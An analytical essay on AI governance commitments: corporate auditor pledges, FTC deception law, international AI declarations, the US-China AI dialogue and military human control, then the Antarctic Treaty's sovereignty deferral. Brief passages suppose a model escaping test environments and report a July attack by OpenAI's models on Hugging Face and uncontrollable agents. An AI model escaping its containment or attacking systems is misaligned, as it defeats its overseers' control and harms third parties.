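The dates rule out some readings. Before the meeting, a company without an auditor could say that it was still looking for one. If it has none on 1 January 2027, it has missed the milestone however anyone reads the word "auditor". But the December deadline settles only when a company must act, not what counts as an audit. OpenAI had already presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the Accord, so it can say that it complied before officials set the deadline. A critic can answer that those agreements are too narrow to count as an audit of its controls.

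Some of the December wording raised new questions. In September the auditor's task was to assess a company's controls, but in December it was to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing the models. The companies promised in September to prevent "unintended" access to technical systems, while the December statement refers to "unexpected" access. Suppose a company warns in a safety report that its model sometimes tries to escape from test environments, and the model then escapes. The company didn't intend the escape, but could hardly call it unexpected. A company that wanted a lenient reading could argue that the December wording doesn't cover dangers it had predicted.

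The dates are also in an odd order, since companies are to hire an auditor a month before they must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably apply. Those standards might be common to all six companies, as "minimum" suggests, or specific to each, as "internal" suggests. If each company writes its own, the audits will again be hard to compare.

### A review framework that outsiders cannot read

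Anyone can read the Accord and dispute its wording, but the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release was still secret in early September. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump postponed a ceremony in May for an earlier version of the executive order behind the framework, after technology billionaires persuaded him to back off. He signed a new version less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The order asks companies to give the government early access to their models, and it cut the time for voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

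Suppose a company gives officials a model ten days before release. The company has fallen short if the framework calls for a full 30 days of access, but it has met its commitment if 30 days is the most the government may take and officials finished early. An outsider who learns about the ten days can't tell which is true. The framework might also exempt small updates to existing models, or define "frontier" in a way that excludes the model.

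Because the order is public, outsiders can tell that a company has declined the president's request if it gives the government no early access to a major new model. For anything else, they have to rely on the company and the government, both of which have a reason to report that the system works. Even the large developers found the accord's text confusing, and a small developer without a copy couldn't know what compliance would involve.

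The best argument for secrecy is that the details of a test could help attackers, or help a developer train a model to pass it. That would justify withholding the tests, but not the timetable, the definition of a covered model or the list of what companies have to hand over. ARI's coalition wanted the government to develop the framework transparently as well as publish it.

### When a public promise becomes a deceptive practice

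The Cato Institute suggests that the Accord may be enforceable after all, because its publication could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, act against a company that breaks it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC would accuse the company of misleading its customers about what it does, rather than enforce the Accord itself.

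Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, the agency has to show that a company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The claim, omission or act must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC's simplest case would be against a company that tells customers an independent auditor checks its controls when it has hired no auditor. The FTC would find it harder to act against a company that signed the Accord sincerely and then missed a deadline, because missing the deadline doesn't make the original promise false. It would do better to look for statements the company made after it had stopped doing what it claimed. A company that said only that it "will aim to" hold a board meeting would be harder still to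 act against, because the FTC would have to show that it wasn't really trying.

Ambiguous wording may hurt a company here. Under the 1983 statement, if reasonable consumers could read a claim in more than one way and one reading is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The six executives could sign the same page with different ideas of an "independent" auditor. But if a company advertises its audits as independent, and customers reasonably take this to mean that the auditor has no other business with it, the company's own definition is a poor defence.

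The FTC has used this theory against other voluntary promises for decades, mostly in cases that ended in settlements. In 1998 it accused the website host GeoCities of breaking a promise not to pass on users' personal information without permission. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking its own privacy promises by using Gmail users' information to launch a social network, Buzz, and of falsely claiming to follow the US-EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary data protection scheme. Google settled and accepted independent privacy audits for 20 years. A year later it paid $22.5 million over charges that it had broken the settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. That case is probably the closest precedent for the Accord, because one of the charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the advertising industry's own code of conduct.

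The comparison is limited because Google's privacy promises concerned what it would do with particular people's data, and "robust internal controls" is much less specific. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders, who argued that the company had misled them by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. The court called the code "inherently aspirational". That case concerned securities law, but an AI company could also argue that the word "robust" is aspirational. The commitment to have an external auditor is more concrete and would be harder to dismiss in this way.

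A company might also argue that the Accord is a political statement rather than advertising. Nike made a similar argument after a campaigner sued it under California's consumer laws over its public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's supreme court held that such statements could count as commercial speech. Nike settled the next year, so no court decided whether the statements were true.

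If an auditor tells the board committee that a company's controls don't work and the company keeps advertising them, the audit report would be strong evidence against it. A company that foresees this has a reason to ask its auditor narrow questions. A favourable audit would help the company in court but wouldn't guarantee protection, because a company can mislead customers even when it believes its own claims.

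Even a successful case would probably not lead to a large fine at first. The FTC usually can't impose a penalty for a first deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the federal courts. It normally seeks an order setting out what the company must do, and a company that breaks the order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A voluntary promise can eventually become a legal duty this way, as Google's promises did. But customers can't sue under section 5, and the president chooses the FTC's commissioners, so much depends on whether his administration wants a case. States have similar laws, and California is already using one against OpenAI.

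## What states have signed, from Bletchley to the US-China dialogue

Governments have also been making AI commitments to one another since 2023, at a series of summits and in talks between the United States and China. A company that signs a pledge is already subject to a government at home, but no state accepts another's authority over it. Agreements between states therefore involve a further disagreement about whether anyone outside a country may limit what its developers build.

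### What the Bletchley Declaration asked of its signatories

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, a binding law that sorts AI systems by risk. The United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments and a new executive order. Two weeks before the summit, it had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. That same week, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed using "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back other countries' AI.

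All three signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its strongest sentence describes the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but a government can agree that harm is possible without agreeing to do anything about it. The wording on action is softer. Countries "should consider the importance of" proportionate, pro-innovation regulation. They would build "respective" risk-based policies, while recognising that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

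The word "respective" probably did the most to let governments with different policies sign the same text. The European Union could sign because its AI Act was risk-based, and the United States could sign because its voluntary commitments arguably were too. China could point to its own rules on algorithms and generative AI. Even a government with no rules for frontier models could claim to comply by saying it had studied the risk and decided to wait. But a signatory that called catastrophic harm from AI a fantasy would contradict what it had signed.

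Each signatory emphasised the part of the Declaration that suited it. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister and host, presented it as agreement among the leading AI powers that understanding the risks was urgent. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked for attention to the "full spectrum" of risk, including harms people already suffered from biased or faulty systems. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wanted testing standards accepted worldwide and a system for reporting serious incidents. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister for science and technology, told the summit that countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI".

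None of these accounts is false, but Wu's matters most for what came later. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, an American ban on selling China the best chips looks like a violation of that right. The Declaration does not mention exports, so signing it did not commit China to accept the ban or the United States to lift it.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union agreed on something more definite. They supported a role for governments in testing the next generation of models with leading companies, both before and after release. China was not part of this group.

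### Why the Paris wording failed

The February 2025 Paris summit produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China and India. Its undemanding text called for AI that was open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, for less concentrated markets, and for closer "coordination in international governance". The United States and the United Kingdom still refused to sign.

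Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to the American objections. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and told other governments that partnerships with authoritarian regimes are never worth it in the long run. A softer verb would not have met these objections, because the Trump administration was campaigning at home against the ideas in the statement's title and distrusted one of the other signatories.

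A British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the statement but found that it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

The two refusals show different limits to what vague wording can achieve. A government has to be willing to repeat a phrase, however ambiguous it is. An administration that attacks climate policy gains nothing from being free to define "sustainable" for itself, because its supporters will react to the word. Britain's objection, taken at face value, was about how much the statement was worth. If a vague statement is worth almost nothing, even a small political drawback is reason enough not to sign.

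Britain's stated reason is somewhat doubtful, however, because a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was no clearer about global governance. It may have lowered its expectations of summits, or found it easier to sign once the United States was signing too.

### How the United States could sign in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A day later the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries and organisations.

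"Global governance" can mean an international body with authority over national governments, or rules such a body makes. In that sense Kratsios was consistent, because the New Delhi declaration creates neither. It deals mainly with wider access to AI, repeatedly describes its frameworks as voluntary and non-binding, and calls for respect for national sovereignty. It requires no government to test, limit or report anything. An American official could read it as a written promise that global governance would not happen.

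The phrase can also cover any effort by many states to agree on principles for AI. In that sense, the United States took part on Saturday in the activity it had rejected on Friday. Several other signatories probably see summit declarations as steps towards common rules, and they can now count Washington among the supporters of the process. The text also allows this reading, because it does not forbid later rules, and a voluntary framework may lead to a binding one, as happened with some of China's domestic regulations.

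The United States could endorse the New Delhi declaration only because it required so little. The Paris statement also required little, and the two texts differ more in their wording than in their demands. The Paris statement referred to strengthening international governance, while the New Delhi declaration put sovereignty first. Governments that wanted common limits on frontier AI gained two important signatures but did not get those limits.

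### Two readouts of one agreement

The United States and China have agreed to more with each other than either has at a summit since Bletchley. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The details came during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The two governments published separate readouts instead of a joint text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

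| Subject | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September | What could turn on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | The countries "established" the dialogue | The sides agree on its "establishment" | Whether the dialogue already existed |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Which technology the talks cover |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Nothing beyond the term |
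| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Whether a session in late November is on time |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same channel, for "AI incidents" | What either side has to report |

The sentences are so similar that officials probably agreed on a common draft before each side put in its own vocabulary. The order of the countries' names is not significant, since governments customarily put themselves first.

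The US and China use different terms for the technology. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", and his administration has replaced it with "super intelligence". *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's readout a day later used "AI" throughout. Either Xi had agreed to less than the White House claimed, or China did not think the agreement applied to its own documents.

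In practice the two names seem to cover the same systems. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the talks to cover the testing of advanced models before their release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The administration clearly does not limit the channel to "superintelligence" as researchers usually define it, meaning AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. A very literal reader could say that no such system exists yet, which would leave the American version of the channel with nothing to discuss.

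The two sides have also given different accounts of when the dialogue began. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held the first session as part of the trade talks of 20 to 23 September. But according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the American administration holds that the November talks would be the "inaugural" ones. The White House's own phrase, the "next exchange", fits the Chinese account better.

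In an earlier attempt, Biden administration officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 for what both governments also called a dialogue on AI. The American side raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The series ended after that meeting.

### What the incident channel is for

Neither readout defines an incident. Bessent described the channel as a way for the two sides to alert each other to "serious" incidents, a word that appears in neither text. Yeni Safak reported that he has also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects for the talks. These examples reflect Washington's concerns and are not a definition that Beijing has accepted.

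The July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, another American company, would have been hard to classify, because the terms "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" fit three meanings equally well. If an incident means harm to the other country, the United States might have had nothing to report. If it means that a developer lost control of a frontier model, the United States should have told China at once, since the same agents could have broken into a server in Shanghai. If it means a danger to international peace, the attack probably falls short.

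The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer comparison for the channel than the 1963 nuclear hotline, which commentators have cited. The two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Applying that definition still took judgement, but both sides knew what kind of event to look for and how fast they had to act. The AI readouts contain a promise to set up a means of reporting, but no definition of a reportable event, no deadline and no duty to report.

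A channel without such rules can still be useful. If what looks like a Chinese AI agent attacks an American power company, Washington can ask Beijing whether anyone ordered the attack before deciding how to respond. But the channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries had long had a line for such calls. China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

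### Whether the November session took place

The two governments gave a date for the next session but no agenda. The American text used "by November", which can mean before the month begins or, more loosely, before it ends. China's State Council wrote "in November", and its Commerce Ministry wrote "before the end of November". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, stated that both sides had confirmed 27 November and that preparations were under way through the channels used for trade talks. That date fits both Chinese statements, but it fits the American text only on the looser reading.

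It is unclear whether officials met that day, because no public report of the session is known, from either government or anyone else. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still carried a caption saying the session was due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it. If they postponed the session instead, both governments missed the only deadline in their September readouts, and neither had to explain why.

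An American official might argue that Trump and Xi had already held the "next exchange" when they discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. A Chinese official would find this harder to argue, because China's Commerce Ministry treats the dialogue as a series of sessions led by He and Bessent.

### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI.

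A day later Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on that subject. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. The evidence for the agreement is therefore an American minister's description. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with such an agreement, but he could want people to control AI in general without having promised anything about weapons.

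Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Suppose a general approves an attack on an air base, and an AI system then spends six hours choosing targets and firing without asking anyone. The army has kept the promise about major actions, because a person launched the operation, but has broken the promise about any military decision, because the system made dozens of them alone.

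The word "involved" is just as vague. An officer who has to approve 200 of the system's recommendations in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to decide anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

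Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, which the White House put in writing, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also had no means of verification, but it covered one specific decision, so a government that handed that decision to a machine could not plausibly claim to have kept its word.

Trump's own account of Shenzhen was broader and vaguer. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Before the September summit he had wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and said China felt the same. The American reading of the talks had apparently shifted in two months from an exchange of views towards shared rules, although the September readouts had not changed.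 Trump talks loosely, and he may have meant only that each country would write its own rules.

### Who may limit a country's frontier development

No text between states settles this question. The United States has given the bluntest answer for itself, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry repeated, days after the September summit, that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing has not, however, offered to let the United Nations decide which models Chinese companies may train. A forum in which every state has a voice may appeal to China mainly because Washington would not control it.

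States already limit one another's AI without each other's consent. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer in California or Hangzhou can avoid the law by staying out of that market, so the law doesn't restrict what it builds and sells elsewhere. American chip controls are more restrictive because they make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models, including models that would never leave China.

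China and the United States can both cite the New Delhi declaration's respect for national sovereignty to defend their positions on chips, so it does not resolve their disagreement. China can argue that a sovereign state has the right to develop its own technology without obstruction, while the United States can argue that a sovereign state decides what leaves its own territory.

A state that fears another's models can also appeal to sovereignty. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. If a government knows that a developer at home keeps losing control of agents that attack foreign hospitals, the affected states could argue that it has to intervene. The argument is much weaker when a model is powerful but nothing has gone wrong yet, which is when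 a limit on development would do the most good. The Bletchley Declaration recognises that many AI risks are "inherently international", but it does not give anyone the right to impose such a limit.

### Whether safety talks limit competition

Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States had to stay ahead in the race. He called Chinese models dangerous because attackers use them, and described American laboratories at the frontier as the best defence. On this view, faster American progress is a safety measure, so agreeing to a Chinese request for mutual restraint would make the world less safe.

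American policy in November was consistent with that. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the rules took effect on the day of the meeting, require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempt companies based in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures.

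Beijing has never accepted the separation so plainly. Its foreign ministry describes the AI dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and a Chinese official could easily argue that a new chip restriction violates all three. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, came close to this argument in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), where he called on Washington to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. China also used the Geneva talks of 2024 to protest against American restrictions. It could easily do so again, because He Lifeng and Bessent lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks.

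However, China has not made talks conditional on an end to the chip controls. It agreed to the dialogue while earlier controls were in force, and Xi called for more cooperation on AI safety the day the new rules took effect. The American position is also somewhat flexible. Before the meeting, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

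The readouts could have kept the subjects separate with a without-prejudice clause, stating that nothing in the dialogue affects either side's position on trade in chips or its own right to develop AI. They contain no such clause, and Bessent's remark on television cannot replace one, because he spoke only for Washington. Its absence affects what officials can safely tell each other. An American who explains how to test a model for dangerous abilities may help a Chinese competitor improve its model. A Chinese official may decide not to report that a model has escaped its developer's control, because the report would give Washington an argument for the next chip restriction.

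## The Antarctic Treaty: sovereignty claims set aside since 1959

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 depends on a without-prejudice clause, which the US-China readouts lack. The twelve states that signed it disagreed about who owned Antarctica and whether anyone did, but they left the question open and agreed to run the continent together. The treaty came into force on 23 June 1961 and now has 58 parties, which still disagree about who owns the continent.

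*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) is binding. It uses "shall" throughout and required every signatory to ratify it, and the United States registered it with the United Nations. Its survival is therefore evidence about deferring sovereignty claims, not about non-binding texts such as the AI commitments. A non-binding text on Antarctica has done worse. In August 2026 Russia's embassy in New Zealand told Izvestia that a joint statement by the two countries on Antarctic cooperation was still formally valid but was only declaratory and had lost its relevance. This is one case, described by one side, but both countries remain bound by the treaty.

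### Who claims Antarctica

Britain made the first claim in 1908, followed by New Zealand in 1923 and France in 1924, according to *Development of Fisheries and the Role of CCAMLR*. Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina had also made claims by the 1940s. The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, the part of the continent closest to South America. One large sector of the continent is unclaimed.

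Oude Elferink (2002), in *The Continental Shelf of Antarctica*, sorts the states into three groups. The seven claimants think they own land and the waters next to it. The United States and Russia have claimed nothing and recognise nobody's claim, but each maintains a "basis of claim", meaning past activities, such as exploration, that could later support a claim. Most other states recognise no claims and maintain no basis of claim.

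Before the treaty, these differences had begun to cause trouble. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay on the Peninsula. Britain applied to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but neither Argentina nor Chile would accept the court's jurisdiction. But during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, twelve countries ran research stations across the continent on the informal understanding that the work would not affect anyone's claim. The same twelve countries then negotiated the treaty.

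### Article IV, step by step

| Provision | Whom it mainly protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody renounces a claim already made | The seven claimants | Chile can sign and still call its sector Chilean |
| Nobody renounces or weakens a "basis of claim" | The United States and Russia | Russia can still rely on its early voyages of exploration |
| Nobody's position on recognising other states' claims changes | States that recognise no claims | Belgium can work with France without accepting the French claim |
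| Nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, or create sovereignty | Every party | A new station has no legal weight |
| Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force | Every party | The unclaimed sector stays unclaimed |

The first three provisions preserve the positions that existed in 1961, and the last two stop anyone from improving them. Under the treaty, acts also cannot be used as a basis for "denying" a claim. If Russia builds a station in the Australian sector without asking Australia, and Australia does nothing, Russia cannot later cite this as proof that Australia had lost control.

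Article IV defers the question of ownership openly, which Resolution 242 did not do for the extent of Israel's withdrawal.

### What a claimant gains by building a station

Suppose Chile built a station on the Peninsula in 1970, on land that Britain and Argentina also claim. Without article IV, the station could have strengthened Chile's legal title. A state can acquire land that belongs to nobody by intending to act as its sovereign and actually exercising authority there, and in a remote place a little may be enough. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice upheld Denmark's title to Eastern Greenland against Norway on fairly thin evidence, partly because no rival had shown a better title. Chile would therefore have had reason to open a post office and register births at its station. Britain would have had to protest, and preferably build its own station, because a court might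 treat its silence as acceptance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chile had carried out 5 official acts in the area before the treaty and 20 since, and Britain 8 before and 3 since. A judge who simply counted acts, a cruder method than any real court would use, would find Chile ahead by 25 to 11. But article IV requires the judge to ignore everything after June 1961, which puts Britain ahead by 8 to 5. Since the later acts don't affect either country's legal position, neither has a legal reason to try to outdo the other.

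The later acts would probably still not count if the treaty ended. The clause covers anything "taking place while the present Treaty is in force", and ending a treaty does not normally undo the legal situation it created. Chile could try to argue that the clause had ended with the treaty. It would also have people and buildings in Antarctica, which might matter more than a legal argument if the other countries had stopped cooperating.

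Governments still act as though having people in Antarctica strengthens a territorial claim. Argentina and Chile have sent families to live at their bases, and in 1978 a child was born at Argentina's Esperanza base. A station also has uses that article IV doesn't cover. It produces research and can help a country that joined later gain the right to vote at the treaty's meetings.

The clause protects a country's claim to territory better than its ability to govern there. Under article VIII, inspectors, exchanged scientists and their staff are subject only to their own country's courts. If governments disagree over who has jurisdiction over anyone else, they must consult each other. Australia faced this problem when an animal welfare group sued a Japanese whaling company for killing whales in waters off the sector Australia claims. *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015), which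 draws lessons for space from Antarctica, recounts that Australian courts at first rejected the case because they could not enforce a ruling and hoped to avoid a conflict with Japan. The group later won an injunction, which the company ignored. If a claimant never enforces its law, its sovereignty looks weaker, but if it does, other states have to object.

### Demilitarisation, inspection and consensus

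A state might accept that a rival's station gives the rival no legal title to the land but still fear that the rival will put missiles there. Article I therefore bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers and military equipment may support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

Article VII lets any state with a vote in the treaty's meetings appoint observers to check compliance. They have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station, installation and piece of equipment, and to ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. States must also announce their expeditions and stations in advance. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a Japanese team inspected South Africa's station on 7 February 2010. Inspectors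 do not need permission from whoever claims the land, so a visit raises no question of sovereignty.

The states with a vote are the "consultative parties". The original twelve have a permanent vote, and a later member has a vote while it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity". A measure takes effect only once all the consultative parties entitled to take part in the meeting have approved it, so a claimant can block any measure against its claim.

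That protection has made agreement harder to reach as the group has grown. If each state independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal (an invented figure), twelve states would all agree 78% of the time, while today's 29 consultative parties would all agree only 56% of the time.

The treaty is also hard to leave. Since June 1991 any consultative party has been able to demand a conference to review it, and no party is known to have done so. A party may withdraw only if such a conference approves an amendment that fails to come into force within two years, and the withdrawal takes effect two years after notice. Leaving therefore takes at least four years from the time a government receives the amendment. No party can force the sovereignty question into court, because under article XI every party to a dispute must consent before it goes to the International Court of Justice.

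### The "bifocal" wording of 1980

Fishing was harder to reconcile with the deferral than research was. By the 1970s, trawlers could catch very large quantities of krill, the small crustaceans that most Antarctic whales, seals and birds eat. Coastal states were also gaining the right under international law to control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. Australia could therefore claim control of fishing off its Antarctic sector, while the United States insisted that the sector had no coastal state. An American official told the Senate in 1978 that his government did not recognise claims of sovereignty or maritime jurisdiction south of 60°S.

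The 1980 Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources dealt with this partly through the area it covers, which includes the treaty area south of 60°S and the seas further north up to the line where cold Antarctic water sinks beneath warmer water. That northern belt contains islands such as Kerguelen and Crozet, which everyone accepts as French. Article IV, as reproduced in CCAMLR's *The Convention for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CAMLR Convention)*, protects "any right or claim or basis of claim to exercise coastal state jurisdiction" throughout this area.

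A French official can read this as protecting France's rights both around Kerguelen and off the sector of Antarctica that France claims. An American official can read the same words as protecting rights around Kerguelen only, because in the American view no coastal state exists further south. Lawyers call the wording "bifocal", after the spectacles. Oude Elferink also describes both this wording and article IV of the 1959 treaty as constructive ambiguity, though the term fits this wording better.

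The ambiguity worked because both sides could obey the same catch limits without choosing a reading. It has worked less well around islands whose ownership is in dispute. Miller (2015), in *CCAMLR Conservation Measures*, describes the conference chairman's statement of 19 May 1980 on the waters around Kerguelen and Crozet. The statement also covers other islands where all the parties recognise "the existence of State sovereignty". Britain and Argentina both claim South Georgia. Britain can say that the statement covers the island because everyone accepts that some state is sovereign there, while Argentina can say that it doesn't because the parties disagree about which one. In 2021 Russia blocked the usual catch limit for toothfish around the island. Britain licensed the fishery anyway under its own law, Argentina protested, and the United States refused to accept the fish as legally caught.

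### A war and a failed convention

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, which Britain also claims and governs, on 2 April 1982. The marine convention came into force five days later, and the commission that runs it, CCAMLR, held its first meeting in Hobart from 25 May to 11 June, according to CCAMLR's *40 Years of the Convention*. Argentine troops in the Falklands did not surrender until 14 June, so two of the convention's signatories were fighting each other throughout the meeting. The fighting never reached the treaty area, although British forces retook an island just north of it.

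This is good evidence that the deferral could survive a war between two claimants. It is weaker evidence that the treaty kept the war out of Antarctica, because both countries had most of their forces further north and little to gain from fighting over research huts in winter.

Minerals made the sovereignty question harder to defer, because a mining company needs an exclusive right to a site and someone has to grant it. After six years of talks, the parties adopted a minerals convention in June 1988. To avoid the sovereignty question again, the drafters described the seabed it covered by the "geographic extent of the continental shelf", so they never had to mention a coastal state.

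Both sides accepted the wording, but the convention failed anyway. In 1989 Australia and France, both claimants, refused to ratify it and called for a ban on mining. The Madrid Protocol of 1991 then prohibited all mineral activity except research. The convention's skilfully ambiguous wording had solved the legal problem, but the policy didn't have enough support. The ban was also a safer way to keep the sovereignty claims set aside, since nobody has to decide who may license a mine if mining is illegal.

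The ban has no expiry date, though people often assume it ends in 2048. From that year any consultative party can call a conference to review the Protocol, but lifting the ban would require, among other things, ratification by every state that was a consultative party in 1991.

### Seabed submissions

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea later created a problem for states with Antarctic claims. A coastal state whose continental shelf extends beyond 200 nautical miles must send details of the shelf's outer limit to a scientific commission, normally within ten years. Limits that the state sets based on the commission's recommendations are "final and binding". Oude Elferink warned in 2002 that a recommendation about the Antarctic shelf would give claimants unprecedented recognition as coastal states. But a claimant that sent nothing might seem to have neglected its rights.

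Several claimants kept their positions without asking the commission to rule on them. Australia and Norway sent data on Antarctica and asked the commission not to consider it. Britain, France and New Zealand left Antarctica out of their submissions and reserved the right to include it later. Argentina sent its data in 2009 without asking for a delay, but the commission set the Antarctic part aside.

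Chile followed with its own submission on 28 February 2022, according to the United Nations' *Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS)*. Argentina noted in its reply that Chile had asked the commission to take no action for the time being. At home, however, Chile's president had called the submission "a new milestone" in the exercise of the country's sovereignty, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Piñera joined by Foreign Minister Allamand announce presentation* (2021).

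The United Kingdom cited article IV in reply and stated that it did not recognise Chile's claim or any seabed rights based on it. Neither government gave anything up. One reasonable argument is that a claim to the shelf is a forbidden "enlargement" of a territorial claim. Claimants answer that article IV concerns land, and that seabed rights come with the land automatically. Nobody has to decide who is right as long as the commission does not act on the files.

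### Krill, protected areas and new members

The most damaging disputes today are about conservation. CCAMLR promised in 2009 to create a network of marine protected areas and has so far created two, the second in the Ross Sea in 2016. At the meeting of 19 to 30 October 2026, China and Russia again blocked a protected area of 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. China proposed an area of its own further east, and a new definition under which protected areas would be smaller, temporary and open to some fishing.

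Krill fishing has become harder to control since 2024. The total catch in the south-west Atlantic is limited to 620,000 tonnes a year, and a 2009 measure spread that catch across several zones so that boats would not empty one feeding ground. The measure had to be renewed by consensus. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) recounts that talks on a wider package failed that year and that China and Russia blocked the renewal. Boats could then take the whole catch in one place. In August 2025 they reached the limit and the season closed early for the first time. Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025), drawing on the conservation group WWF, attributed the early closure to the lapse of the measure. Boats reached the limit and the season closed early again in 2026. That October,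 Norway proposed a higher limit but failed to win consensus.

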